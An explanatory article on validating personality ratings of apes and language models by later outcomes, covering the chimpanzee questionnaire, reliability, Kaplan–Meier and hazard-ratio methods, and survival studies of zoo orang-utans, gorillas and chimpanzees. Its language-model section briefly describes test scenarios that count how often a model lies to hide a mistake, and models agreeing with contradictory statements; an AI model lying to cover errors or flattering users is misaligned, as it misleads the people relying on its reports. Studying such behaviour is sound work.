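# Predicting later outcomes as a test of trait ratings for animals and language models

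## How traits of animals and language models are rated

People who work with animals describe them much as they describe each other, calling one chimpanzee timid and another a bully. To rate a trait, someone who knows the animal scores how strongly it shows a described characteristic, usually on a scale from 1 to 7. Researchers have collected such ratings from keepers and field workers since at least the 1970s, mostly for apes and monkeys. Critics have long objected that the raters project human qualities onto animals that may not have them. One way to test the ratings is to check whether they predict later events in the animals' lives, such as illness or early death. More recently, researchers have also given trait scores to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and much the same objection applies to those scores.

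Rating is one way to study an animal's personality, meaning the differences in behaviour between individuals that persist over time and across situations. In *Potential applications of personality assessments to the management of non-human primates*, Norman, Rowden and Cowlishaw (2021) reviewed 69 studies of primates and found that two-thirds used trait ratings. Of the studies that used ratings, 58% used the Hominoid Personality Questionnaire. In other studies, observers recorded what the animals did in their usual surroundings (behavioural coding) or how they reacted to a small experiment, such as being shown an unfamiliar object (a context test).

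### The chimpanzee questionnaire

Weiss, Wilson and colleagues (2017) describe the questionnaire's history in *Personality in the chimpanzees of Gombe National Park*. In 1997 James King and A. J. Figueredo published ratings of 100 zoo chimpanzees on 43 items. They took 41 of these items from a list of words for human personality. Later versions added eleven items, for a total of 54.

Each item is a trait word followed by one to three sentences on what the trait looks like in an ape. *Personality links with lifespan in chimpanzees* (Altschul and colleagues, 2018) describes a "Fearful" animal as one that "reacts excessively to real or imagined threats", for instance by screaming, grimacing or running away. Raters give a chimpanzee a 1 if they see almost none of this and a 7 if they see an extremely large amount. The description makes raters less likely to interpret the trait word differently.

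For example, in *Assessing Chimpanzee Personality and Subjective Well-Being in Japan* (Weiss, Inoue-Murayama and colleagues, 2009), 46 raters filled in questionnaires about 146 chimpanzees in seven zoos, two research institutes and a sanctuary. The raters worked at these places and had no training in rating, but on average they had known the animal they rated for almost five years. The researchers asked them to go by overall impressions rather than estimate how often the animal did particular things, and not to discuss their ratings with each other. Each chimpanzee received about three completed questionnaires, which the researchers averaged item by item.

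Each animal has 54 average ratings, and these overlap. A chimpanzee rated high on "playful" is usually rated high on "active" too. Researchers therefore use a statistical procedure, principal components analysis, to find groups of items that rise and fall together, and they treat each group as one broad trait, or dimension. Chimpanzee ratings have usually produced six dimensions. In Japan, these six accounted for about 69% of the variation in the original 43 items. The table lists some of the items in each dimension.

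| Dimension | Items that raise the score | Items that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | dominant, decisive, persistent, bullying | submissive, timid, fearful |
| Extraversion | active, playful, friendly | solitary, lazy, depressed |
| Conscientiousness | predictable | impulsive, reckless, aggressive, distractible |
| Agreeableness | sympathetic, helpful, gentle | none |
| Neuroticism | excitable, autistic | stable, cool |
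| Openness | curious, inventive, innovative | none |

Five of the six chimpanzee traits take their names from research on human personality, and these names can mislead. One item raises a chimpanzee's conscientiousness score and thirteen lower it, so a high score mostly means the animal is not impulsive, reckless or quarrelsome. The item "fearful" lowers the dominance score and is not part of neuroticism, where a newcomer would expect to find it.

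The arithmetic is simple. For wild chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania, Weiss and colleagues used a shortened questionnaire of 24 items and printed their formulas. Agreeableness is the plain average of "sympathetic", "helpful" and "sensitive". Dominance includes an item that points the other way, so the formula has to flip it:

dominance = (dominant − dependent + decisive + 8) / 3

A chimpanzee might be rated 6 for "dominant", 2 for "dependent" and 5 for "decisive". "Dependent" is reverse-scored, so the 2 becomes 8 − 2 = 6. The chimpanzee's score is the average of 6, 6 and 5, which is 17/3, or about 5.7 on the original scale of 1 to 7.

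The same six dimensions may not appear in another species, or even in another group of chimpanzees. *Personality and subjective well-being in orangutans (Pongo pygmaeus and Pongo abelii)* (Weiss, King and Perkins, 2006) found five dimensions in ratings of 152 orangutans, none of them resembling conscientiousness. *Personality in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* notes that some teams have also found five in chimpanzees. In the Japanese ratings, four dimensions matched the American ones closely, but neuroticism and openness fell short of the usual standard for a match. Weiss and colleagues attributed this to the small number of items used to measure those two.

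Keepers often fill in a second, much shorter form about how well the animal's life is going. It has four questions, each with the same scale of 1 to 7:

- What is the balance between the animal's good moods and its bad ones?
- How much pleasure and satisfaction does it get from its dealings with others?
- How well does it succeed in achieving its own goals?
- How happy would the rater be to live as that animal for a week?

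The last question is meant to capture overall satisfaction. For the Japanese chimpanzees, answers to the four questions were so closely correlated that a single dimension accounted for 89% of their variation, so the researchers averaged them. Animals rated higher for dominance and extraversion also had higher well-being, with correlations of about 0.5 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). However, mostly the same people filled in both the trait and well-being forms, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledged that the raters' beliefs about what makes an animal happy might have influenced these correlations.

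### Reliability and validity

Before asking what a rating means, researchers check its reliability, which is whether a second attempt would give the same result. The psychologist Zhicheng Lin uses a thermometer as an example in *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027). If its readings for one healthy person are 98.6°F, then 103.2°F, then 95.1°F, it cannot be used to determine whether that person has a fever.

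One way to check a rating is to have the same rater repeat it on another day. This happened by accident at Gombe, where a field assistant rated the same chimpanzee twice, three days apart. His two sets of 24 answers correlated at 0.66. One rater and one chimpanzee are weak evidence, but they give a rough idea of how much a knowledgeable rater's answers can change in a few days.

More often the second attempt comes from another rater. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which compares two quantities. Call B the amount by which ratings differ from one animal to the next, and E the amount by which raters disagree about particular animals, after allowing for the fact that some raters are more generous than others. With k raters per animal:

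reliability of one rater = (B − E) / (B + (k − 1)E)

reliability of the average of k raters = (B − E) / B

If B is 10, E is 2 and there are three raters, one rater has a reliability of 0.57 and the average of the three has a reliability of 0.80. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel, which is why researchers ask several keepers.

In the Japanese study, a single rater's reliability ranged from 0.02 for "unemotional" to 0.58 for "dominant". The mean across the 54 items was low, at 0.28. Dimensions are more reliable because each combines several items, and their reliabilities after averaging over raters ranged from 0.60 for conscientiousness to 0.85 for dominance. Altschul and colleagues describe agreement between people rating chimpanzees as comparable to the agreement found in studies of human personality. The same form can be far less reliable for other animals. In *Personality,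 subjective well-being, and the serotonin 1a receptor gene in common marmosets* (Weiss, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2021), three keepers rated marmosets, and a single keeper's reliability on the four well-being questions was between 0.10 and 0.16, compared with roughly 0.5 for the chimpanzees in Japan.

Lin explains that the correlation between a measure and any outside fact cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. For the conscientiousness ratings from Japan, that limit is about 0.77, however strong the true connection might be.

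A rating is valid if it reflects the trait it names, and a consistent rating is not necessarily valid. Lin illustrates this with a thermometer made for human bodies. In boiling water, it gives the same reading every time because it is stuck at the top of its scale, so its readings are consistent but give almost no information about the water's temperature.

Agreement between several keepers doesn't show that their ratings are accurate, because they may share a mistaken impression. Uher and Visalberghi (2016), in *Observations versus assessments of personality*, compared 49 people's ratings of 150 capuchins, which are South American monkeys, with 146 measurements of what the monkeys did in 17 situations. They found substantial biases in the ratings, which they traced partly to stereotypes, and found that people read the same item in different ways. They argue that high agreement shows only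 that raters gave similar numbers, not that they were judging the same behaviour. For example, two keepers might both give a large male a 6 for "aggressive", one remembering a fight last spring and the other relying on a general belief about large males.

The Japanese study is decent evidence that ratings don't come mainly from cultural differences in ideas about animals. If they did, Japanese and American raters should have produced different patterns, but the patterns were mostly similar. The items on which Americans agreed most were largely those on which the Japanese agreed most, with a correlation of 0.78. The comparison can't rule out a prejudice that keepers everywhere share, since that would also produce similar patterns. In the same data, chimpanzees in research institutes were rated a full standard deviation lower on conscientiousness than those in zoos. Weiss and colleagues suggested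 that the cause might be the raters' relationship with the animals rather than the animals themselves.

Researchers check trait ratings against other evidence, such as behaviour. *Sex differences in longitudinal personality stability in chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees rated high for dominance also attacked and displayed more, and submitted less, when observers recorded their behaviour independently. Researchers also check whether ratings are stable over time. One group rated 24 Gombe chimpanzees in 1973 on a different questionnaire, and their ratings corresponded to those that Tanzanian field assistants gave nearly forty years later. *Personality traits, rank attainment, and siring success* also cites work connecting dominance and conscientiousness ratings with the amount of grey matter in one region of the brain.

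### Trait scores for language models

A language model is a program that predicts what comes next in a text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing. They then adjust it, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people mark the answers they prefer and further training makes such answers more likely. Developers also replace models with new versions, and two versions sold under one name may respond differently to the same prompt (the text that a user or researcher types in). A trait score, which is a number for one trait of a model, therefore applies to a particular version.

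The easiest way to get a trait score is to give the model a questionnaire written for people and add up its answers. Apes can't answer questionnaires, so the primate work has no equivalent. The method has well-known problems. Lin describes models that agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", probably because training rewarded agreement itself. Personality profiles also change when researchers reverse the order of the answer options or label them with letters instead of numbers. Even stable answers may not reflect a trait, because the questionnaires are all over the internet and a model may reproduce the usual pattern of replies. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave stable personality scores for about four months, but a prompt that assigned it a character could shift them.

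Researchers can instead collect text that the model has written and have judges score it for traits such as warmth or honesty. The judges may be people, or another language model given written instructions. This method is the closest to a keeper's rating of an animal. Agreement among judges is calculated the same way as agreement among keepers, and it has the same weakness, since judges who all mistake politeness for kindness will agree with each other. The judges also know the model far less well than a keeper knows an animal, because a keeper has watched the animal for years, while a judge typically sees a batch of replies to prompts that someone else picked.

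The remaining method resembles the context tests for animals. A researcher writes a scenario, such as an office task in which lying would hide a mistake, runs the model through it many times and counts how often it lies. The score is therefore based on the model's behaviour rather than a description of it. Small details of the set-up can still affect the results a lot. Lin reports that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in moral dilemmas reversed many of the preferences that earlier researchers had found. Researchers can also make a model's answers almost perfectly repeatable by turning off the randomness in how it picks words, but this may be the setting least like ordinary use.

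The validity of trait ratings is harder to establish for language models than for apes. Few people doubt that a chimpanzee can be afraid, so a rating of its fearfulness can be right or wrong. A model can produce the sentence "I worry about the future", but no one has established that it has the things that worry involves in a person. Lin argues that researchers should not take the human trait for granted and should work out what its counterpart in a computer program would be. That could take a long time. Meanwhile, researchers can check whether ratings predict later outcomes without settling that question first. Among the male chimpanzees that keepers had rated, the more agreeable ones lived longer. Researchers can also follow a language model after it is rated, once a developer releases it and people start to use it. They would need to decide which later outcomes would show that a rating,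 of an ape or of a model, was right or wrong.

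## What it means for a rating to predict a later outcome

Psychologists worked out what counts as a prediction while studying the tests that schools and employers use to choose people. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes the usual study, in which an investigator gives people a test, obtains "an independent criterion measure" for the same people, and calculates the correlation between the two. The criterion is something outside the test that the scores should match, such as grades or output at work. The evidence is predictive if the investigator measures the criterion some time after the test, and concurrent if both are measured at about the same time.

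The same procedure works for a keeper's rating of an ape or for a language model's trait score. It has four requirements:

- The rating comes before the outcome.
- The record of the outcome does not depend on the rater.
- The researchers know each subject's exposure, meaning the time or amount of use in which the outcome could have happened.
- The rating improves on what the researchers could have predicted from facts they already had, such as the subject's age and sex and how often the outcome had happened before.

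### What each requirement rules out

The rating has to come before the outcome because people who know the outcome describe what came before it differently. A keeper who has seen a male chimpanzee die from a wound may remember him as a fighter, even if she would have called him average a year earlier. Altschul and colleagues had ratings of 556 chimpanzees and left out 18, some because keepers had rated them only after they died.

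Researchers can make a similar mistake even with ratings that are years old, by choosing an explanation after they have seen the results. If gentle males die young, perhaps they lost out on food, and if they live long, perhaps they avoided fights. Both explanations are plausible, so a researcher who is free to choose between them can explain either result. Making many comparisons also raises the chance of a false finding. Six dimensions in two sexes allow twelve comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of looking real by luck, and the twelve are independent, the chance that at least one looks real is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

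Death is the easiest outcome to record independently of the ratings, because a zoo writes down the date whatever the keeper thought of the animal. Illness is harder, since a keeper who considers an ape frail may call the vet sooner. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, advise medical researchers to choose an outcome that nobody can misclassify, and for that reason prefer death from any cause to death from a particular cause.

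Ratings may also not be independent of the outcome if the raters already know it. *The accuracy and quality of image-based artificial intelligence for muscle-invasive bladder cancer* reviews 21 studies of programs that predict from scans whether a tumour has grown into the bladder wall. In two of the studies, the people who marked up the scans already knew the laboratory result for the tumour. Twelve others didn't report whether the people marking up the scans knew it.

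An independent criterion can still be a poor one. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a drawing test checked against a psychiatrist's judgement that a patient is "rigid". The psychiatrist's reason is that the patient, though easy-going, leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. The test may well be as good a guide to rigidity as that action, so a disagreement between the test and the psychiatrist would be little evidence of which was wrong.

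A count of outcomes means little without the exposure, meaning the time or number of conversations in which the outcome could have occurred. An ape that keepers rated last year has been followed for only one year, while the chimpanzees in Altschul and colleagues' study were followed for 7 to 24 years. For a language model, ten harmful replies in a thousand conversations is a much higher rate than ten in ten million.

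Researchers probably neglect the comparison with earlier knowledge more easily than the other requirements. Keepers tend to rate young chimpanzees as more playful, and young chimpanzees are less likely to die soon, so "playful" would predict survival even if the rating only reflected age. Past behaviour can also explain why a rating predicts an outcome. If an ape bit three people last year, a rating of "aggressive" is useful for predicting bites only if it predicts them better than last year's count does.

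### Predictive and concurrent evidence

Concurrent evidence is much quicker to collect and isn't obviously worse. Schmitt (1984) pooled studies of tests for choosing employees and found that concurrent and predictive designs gave roughly equal correlations, so someone who only wants to know how strongly a hiring test relates to job performance may not need to wait for a predictive study.

Measuring the outcome later rules out some of the other explanations for a correlation. Suppose keepers rate an ape as "lazy" in the same week that a vet finds it has heart disease. The disease may have made the ape sluggish, or the keepers may have heard the diagnosis. If the diagnosis comes five years after the rating, the keepers can't have known about it, and the disease is less likely to have caused the laziness. It still could have, because an animal can be ill for a long time before anyone notices.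 So a death in the month after a rating is weaker evidence than one ten years later.

### Signs and samples

Predictions also differ in how closely the test resembles the outcome. In 1968 the psychologists Wernimont and Campbell distinguished samples from signs (explained in Niessen, Meijer and Tendeiro, 2016, *Predicting Performance in Higher Education Using Proximal Predictors*). A sample is a test of the same behaviour as the outcome, such as a typing test for a typist, while a sign is a different kind of indicator, such as a personality questionnaire. Cronbach and Meehl credit an earlier version of the idea to Florence Goodenough.

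Wernimont and Campbell argued that samples predict better, and a study by Niessen and colleagues illustrates this. A Dutch university gave three tests to 851 applicants for its psychology degree. One was a small version of the first course, in which applicants studied two chapters of the textbook and answered 40 multiple-choice questions about them. The others tested English reading and mathematics. Among the applicants who enrolled, the textbook test had a correlation of 0.49 with average first-year grades, compared with 0.29 for the mathematics test and 0.25 for the English test.

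The university also had school grades for about 200 of the students, so the researchers could compare the textbook test with information that was already available. For these students, school grades and the test together accounted for 31% of the variation in first-year grades. The test added only 4 percentage points to what school grades could predict, while school grades added 15 to what the test could predict. Either could predict the remaining 12 points. A correlation of 0.49 looks less impressive after this comparison, though the test is still useful for foreign applicants, whose school grades are hard to compare.

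Samples predict well but are weak evidence about traits. A student who studied two chapters successfully will probably study the next ten successfully too, and we can explain this without naming a trait. Ability, effort, interest in psychology and a quiet place to study could all carry over from the test to the course. The textbook test predicted grades in statistics as well as the mathematics test did (0.34 for both), and Niessen and colleagues suspect that it partly measured motivation, which its scores can't separate from ability.

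A successful prediction from a sign is harder to explain without a lasting trait. Keepers who rated a chimpanzee as "gentle" had not seen how long it would live, and gentleness doesn't resemble a long life. If gentle chimpanzees do live longer, something must connect the two, possibly a lasting trait of the animal. A rating that only recorded recent good behaviour would be less likely to predict a death fifteen years later.

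The trait a test is meant to measure is only one possible explanation for its correlation with an outcome. In an example from Cronbach and Meehl, a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also take failure badly. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could threaten the students with losing money instead. Anxious students should sweat again, while ambitious students have less reason to.

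Many ratings fall somewhere between a sign and a sample. A keeper who calls an ape "aggressive" is partly remembering its fights, so the rating is close to a sample when used to predict more fights, but it is a sign when used to predict heart disease. Similarly, a language model's lie in a test scenario about office work is a sample of lying at work. Judges' scores for the warmth of its writing would be a sign if they predicted whether it would later help a user defraud someone.

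### Hazard, censoring and left truncation

The share of apes that has died is a poor criterion if the researchers wait long enough, because eventually all of them will have died. *Hazard ratio* gives an example with two cancer treatments. After three years all the patients in both groups were dead, but within the first year everybody on one treatment had died and only 20–25% on the other. Comparing the share dead at three years would miss this difference in timing.

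Survival analysis therefore uses the hazard, which is the risk of the event at a given moment among subjects that have not yet had it. With yearly records, the chance of dying within the year approximates the hazard well when that chance is small. The table shows the arithmetic for imaginary chimpanzees.

| Age | Alive and under observation | Deaths during the year | Yearly risk | Share surviving so far |
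|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 100 | 5 | 5/100 = 0.050 | 0.950 |
| 31 | 80 | 5 | 5/80 = 0.063 | 0.950 × 0.938 = 0.891 |
| 32 | 120 | 9 | 9/120 = 0.075 | 0.891 × 0.925 = 0.824 |

Each yearly risk is the number of deaths divided by the number of animals whose deaths the researchers could have observed that year. The last column is the product of the yearly chances of surviving. This is the Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate survival.

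The second column also changes for reasons other than death. Five animals die at age 30, which should leave 95, but another 15 move to a zoo that doesn't reply to the researchers. Their records are censored, meaning the researchers know only that these animals reached 31. The animals count in the first row, because the researchers were still observing them, and then drop out. Animals that are still alive when a study ends are censored in the same way.

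Excluding censored animals makes survival look worse than it is, because the animals that live longest are the most likely to still be alive when the study ends. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) reports a simulation in which about 31% of the records were censored and the true median survival time was 25. The Kaplan–Meier estimate was 25.1, but deleting the censored records gave 22.1.

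The method assumes that censored animals face the same risk afterwards as those that stay. Clark and colleagues give an example that breaks this assumption, in which patients leave a drug trial because they are getting worse. A zoo could also break it by sending away its most quarrelsome males. The error is small when few animals are lost, and Altschul and colleagues lost track of only 17 of 538 chimpanzees.

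In the third row the number of chimpanzees rises from 75 survivors to 120, because keepers rated 45 more on their 32nd birthdays. These 45 can't go into the earlier rows, because if one of them had died at 30, keepers would not have rated it and it would not be in the data. The correction for left truncation is to start each animal's record at the age when keepers rated it. Without the correction, the 45 would count as survivors at 30 and 31, and the share surviving to 33 would be 0.857 instead of 0.824.

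Alligon and colleagues recount a well-known case of the same error. Researchers reported that actors who won an Academy Award lived almost four years longer than less successful actors. But an actor has to live long enough to win, and the analysis counted the years before the win toward winners' survival. Others reanalysed the data and found no significant difference.

The error distorts results most when older animals get different ratings from younger ones. If the chimpanzees rated gentle were mostly about 35 when keepers rated them, and the rough ones about 15, then without the correction the gentle group would start with an extra twenty years in which none of its members could have died. Gentleness would then appear to lengthen life.

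If the outcome is an illness, an ape that dies of something else can no longer develop it. Such a death is called a competing event, and it needs its own methods. Treating it as ordinary censoring implies that the dead ape is still at risk. Alligon and colleagues cite a study of relapse after stem cell transplants in which this mistake raised the estimated five-year probability of relapse from 0.316 to 0.515.

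### Hazard ratios

A hazard ratio compares the hazards of two groups. Clark and colleagues use the example of a trial in which 164 lung cancer patients received radiotherapy, either alone or with chemotherapy. The cancer came back in 54 of the 78 patients who had both treatments and in 70 of the 86 who had radiotherapy alone. Going by these proportions, chemotherapy cut the risk of relapse by about 15%.

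To use the timing as well, the researchers take each day on which someone relapsed and ask how many relapses each group should have had if the treatments were equally good, given how many patients were still at risk. Added up, this comes to 70.6 for the group with both treatments and 53.4 for the group with radiotherapy alone. The hazard ratio is the observed number over the expected number in one group, divided by the same fraction in the other:

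(54 / 70.6) / (70 / 53.4) = 0.58

At any moment, among patients who had not yet relapsed, those who had chemotherapy were 42% less likely to relapse than similar patients who did not have it. This doesn't mean that 42% fewer patients relapsed, or that patients who had chemotherapy stayed well for 42% longer.

Ratings don't divide animals into two groups, so researchers usually give the hazard ratio for a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the mean. For agreeableness in male chimpanzees, Altschul and colleagues calculated 0.66. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a male's score exceeds the mean, his hazard is

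hazard = (hazard of an average male of the same age) × 0.66^z

A male one standard deviation above the mean in agreeableness has 0.66 times the average risk of dying, and a male one standard deviation below has 1/0.66, or 1.52 times the average. The ratio of the first risk to the second is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 0.44, so at any given age the more agreeable male is a little less than half as likely to die. The formula assumes that this ratio is the same at every age, which statisticians call proportional hazards.

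### From a hazard ratio to years of age

A ratio of 0.66 is hard to picture. Spiegelhalter (2016), in *How old are you, really?*, suggests asking how much younger a person would have to be for the same drop in risk. The method relies on a regularity that Benjamin Gompertz described in 1825. In adults, the risk of dying rises by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In England and Wales the figure is about 10% a year between the ages of 30 and 95, which means that the risk doubles about every seven years. As a formula,

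hazard = A × exp(0.1 × age)

where A is a constant. Being t years younger multiplies the hazard by exp(−0.1 × t). To find the age difference that matches a hazard ratio of 0.66, set the two equal:

exp(−0.1 × t) = 0.66

t = −ln(0.66) / 0.1 = 0.42 / 0.1 ≈ 4 years

A 30-year-old male whose agreeableness is one standard deviation above the mean therefore has about the same risk as an average male of 26. The difference in risk between males one standard deviation above the mean and males one below is equivalent to about 8 years of age. For comparison, by Spiegelhalter's method, smoking 20 cigarettes a day is equivalent to being 8 years older, and eating 50 grams of processed meat a day is equivalent to being 2 years older.

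The estimate of 0.66 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.89, which corresponds to a gap of anywhere from 1 to 7 years. *Happy orang-utans live longer lives* (Weiss, Adams and King, 2011) reported an equivalent gap of about 11 years between orang-utans whose keepers rated their well-being one standard deviation above the mean and those rated one standard deviation below.

The answer also depends on how fast risk rises with age. In *Prediction of Mortality Using On-Line, Self-Reported Health Data*, each extra year of age raised people's risk of dying by 7.6%, not 10%, which makes 0.66 worth nearly 6 years. In chimpanzees, risk may rise faster than 10% a year, since Altschul and colleagues count one chimpanzee year as about one and a half human years. If it rises one and a half times as fast, by 0.15 a year in the formula, 0.66 is worth about 3 years.

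Using a single rate of ageing for all chimpanzees seems reasonable. *Deciphering death*, a commentary on Gompertz's work, describes how George Sacher plotted the logarithm of the death rate against age for various species and generally got straight lines. *The long lives of primates and the 'invariant rate of ageing' hypothesis* compares 39 datasets on humans and other primates. Within a genus, the rate of ageing varied far less than infant mortality or the risks that don't change with age.

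The line flattens in extreme old age. Shibuya, Kutsuna and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Mortality Hazard Ratios into Remaining-Lifespan Measures in Older Adults*, found that the yearly rise for Japanese men was 0.106 between 65 and 89 but only 0.066 between 100 and 110, so the same hazard ratio corresponds to more years of age among the very old.

Spiegelhalter warns against interpreting these conversions as causal without evidence from randomised trials. Revising a chimpanzee's score would not make the animal effectively four years younger, and making it gentler might not either.

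A difference in risk equivalent to several years of age also corresponds to a smaller difference in years of remaining life. Shibuya and colleagues calculate that doubling a 75-year-old Japanese man's risk of death is like making him 5.8 years older, but shortens his median remaining life by only 4.2 years, from 12.6 to 8.4. This is because a man who has reached 81 has already survived the years in which some 75-year-olds will die, so he can expect to die at a later age than they can. The agreeable chimpanzee's four years of age likewise correspond to fewer than four extra years of life.

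## Ratings and survival in zoo apes

Three studies followed captive apes from the time people rated them until many of the animals had died. The psychologist Alexander Weiss, of the University of Edinburgh, worked on all three. Each study covered a different species, and a different rating was associated with longer life in each species.

| | Orang-utans (2011) | Gorillas (2013) | Chimpanzees (2018) |
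|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 184 | 283 | 538 |
| Follow-up | about 7 years | 18 years | 7 to 24 years |
| Rating that went with longer life | well-being | extraversion | agreeableness, in males only |
| Ratings that did not | – | dominance, neuroticism, agreeableness | dominance, extraversion, conscientiousness, neuroticism |

### Orang-utans

Weiss and colleagues used the short well-being form for the orang-utans and had an answer to at least one of its four questions for 172 of the 184 animals. During the study 31 orang-utans died, 25 of them an average of 3.4 years after someone had rated them. The other six presumably died before anyone filled in a form, which would make them half of the twelve animals without ratings.

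The researchers then adjusted for age, sex, species (Sumatran or Bornean) and the number of times each animal had moved between zoos. Orang-utans with higher well-being ratings still lived longer. The difference in risk of death between animals two standard deviations apart in well-being was equivalent to about 11 years of age.

The Gompertz formula turns this back into a hazard ratio. If the risk of dying rises by about 10% a year, as it does in people, then 11 years correspond to a hazard ratio of exp(−0.1 × 11), or 0.33. That covers two standard deviations, so the ratio for one is the square root, about 0.58. With a yearly rise of 7% it would be about 0.68. The effect is large either way, but the estimate rests on 25 deaths and might have been noticeably different if two or three old animals had lived a little longer.

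The well-being form also measures something slightly different from a trait. A keeper who says that an ape is enjoying life may partly be noticing that it is healthy, and some of the 25 may already have been ill when their keepers rated them. Weiss was careful about cause, saying in Live Science's *Happiness a Key to Long Life for Humans and Orangutans* that he hoped to find out how happiness and long life are connected, and then run intervention studies to see whether zoos can make orang-utans happier. Such an experiment could show whether happiness lengthens life or healthy animals simply look happy, which the 2011 data can't.

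### Gorillas

The gorilla study had a longer follow-up. Keepers, volunteers, researchers and caretakers who knew the animals well rated them in 1993. The University of Edinburgh's *Extraverted gorillas* (2015) gives a sample of 298 gorillas, while the Dian Fossey Gorilla Fund's *Outgoing Gorillas Live Longer, Says New Study* (2012) gives 283, in 42 zoos. The researchers probably had ratings for 298 gorillas and usable survival records for 283.

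The ratings gave four dimensions: dominance, extraversion, neuroticism and agreeableness. Over 18 years the more extraverted gorillas lived longer, and the researchers found no link between survival and the other three dimensions. Extraversion here covered sociability, activity, play and curiosity.

Nature World News' *Extrovert gorillas live longer* (2012) repeats a figure from the *Daily Mail*, that extraverted gorillas lived more than 30% longer. This is hard to believe if taken literally, because a gorilla that would otherwise have died at 35 would live past 45. The figure may originally have been a 30% lower risk of dying at any given age. By the formula above, that reduction is equivalent to being about 3.6 years younger, and it adds less than 3.6 years of life.

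The link between sociability and longer survival held regardless of the gorilla's age, sex, upbringing or number of moves between zoos. Moves matter because they break up groups, and zoos might move difficult animals more often. If moving shortens life, unsociable gorillas could die younger because of the moves rather than as a direct effect of their personality.

Accounting for age matters even more, because earlier work cited by Altschul and colleagues shows that extraversion falls steeply as captive gorillas get older. A comparison of extraversion and survival that ignored age would mostly have shown that young gorillas are less likely to die than old ones.

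Nobody knows why extraversion would help. Tara Stoinski, one of the researchers, suggested some explanations but called them speculation. Extraverted gorillas might have stronger immune responses, as sociable rhesus macaques do under stress. They might form social ties that protect them from stress, or they might get less heart disease, which is the main cause of death in captive gorillas. Zoos could check the heart disease explanation against their post-mortem records. If it is right, extraverted gorillas should die of heart disease less often than other gorillas, but of other causes about as often.

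### Chimpanzees

The chimpanzee study is the largest, with 187 deaths, and has the most published detail. It included 538 chimpanzees, 216 males and 322 females, not all of which lived in zoos. Of these, 164 lived at the Yerkes National Primate Research Center in the United States and 175 in American zoos. Another 156 lived in Japanese zoos, research centres and a sanctuary, and the remaining 43 in zoos in Australia, the Netherlands and Scotland.

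Altschul and colleagues analysed the data in two ways. The first was a survival tree, a program that finds the variable most strongly related to survival and splits the animals into two groups at the best cut-off. It repeats this within each group until no further split makes a clear difference. This method doesn't require researchers to choose the shape of the relationship beforehand. The researchers gave the program the six trait ratings, sex, and whether the animal was born in the wild. It split the males just below average agreeableness, and the less agreeable group died sooner (p < 0.027).

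The second analysis was a regression that estimated hazard ratios. It included all six ratings together, so each ratio compares animals that are alike on the other five. The model also let the underlying risk differ between groups of chimpanzees, since laboratory animals may have longer or shorter lives than zoo animals for reasons unrelated to personality. The researchers fitted several curves for how risk changes with age and averaged the results, giving more weight to the curves that fitted better.

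Ratings change as chimpanzees grow older, so the researchers repeated their analyses with scores adjusted for age. They estimated the typical score at each age and used each animal's difference from it. If the typical extraversion score were 5.5 at age 10 and 3.5 at age 40, a chimpanzee rated 5 would count as slightly introverted at 10 and very extraverted at 40.

Altschul and colleagues report these hazard ratios for a difference of one standard deviation in ratings, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. A ratio below 1 means that animals with higher ratings were less likely to die.

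| Rating | Males | Males, adjusted for age | Females | Females, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.66 (0.49 to 0.89) | 0.61 (0.42 to 0.89) | 1.12 (0.83 to 1.50) | 1.24 (0.84 to 1.82) |
| Dominance | 0.98 (0.74 to 1.29) | 0.99 (0.72 to 1.37) | 1.04 (0.83 to 1.30) | 1.05 (0.82 to 1.35) |
| Extraversion | 1.04 (0.71 to 1.51) | 1.01 (0.65 to 1.57) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.67) | 1.02 (0.66 to 1.57) |
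| Conscientiousness | 1.11 (0.78 to 1.58) | 1.19 (0.79 to 1.81) | 1.01 (0.76 to 1.34) | 0.98 (0.70 to 1.38) |
| Neuroticism | 0.91 (0.66 to 1.25) | 0.93 (0.66 to 1.31) | 0.93 (0.73 to 1.17) | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.19) |
| Openness | 1.09 (0.76 to 1.55) | 1.06 (0.78 to 1.46) | 0.77 (0.59 to 0.99) | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.02) |

Agreeableness in males is the only rating whose interval excludes 1 both before and after adjustment for age. The interval for openness in females excludes 1 only before adjustment.

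The null results are uncertain because their intervals include sizeable associations. For male extraversion the interval runs from 0.71 to 1.51, so the data are compatible with anything from a 29% lower to a 51% higher risk for each standard deviation. The lower end is not far from the estimate for agreeableness. Dominance in females is the most precisely estimated of the nulls, and its interval still allows a difference of 17% in one direction or 30% in the other.

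The agreeableness result also depends on separating the sexes. Among females the ratio is above 1. Combining the male and female estimates, weighted by their precision, gives a ratio of about 0.86, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.06, so the link is no longer clear. The gap between the sexes is larger than chance would usually produce (p is about 0.01), but Altschul and colleagues write that they had not necessarily expected an effect in males alone. Norman and colleagues leave out the sex difference in their review and list agreeableness as going with longer life in chimpanzees generally.

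Altschul and colleagues offer an explanation for each null result, and most of the explanations involve captivity. Conscientious people live longer partly because they look after their health, but keepers look after a captive chimpanzee's health regardless of its personality. Wild chimpanzees treat themselves with medicinal plants, but captive ones don't have access to them. Dominance may matter less where food is plentiful and groups are stable. The captive animals had far fewer infant deaths and longer lives than wild ones.

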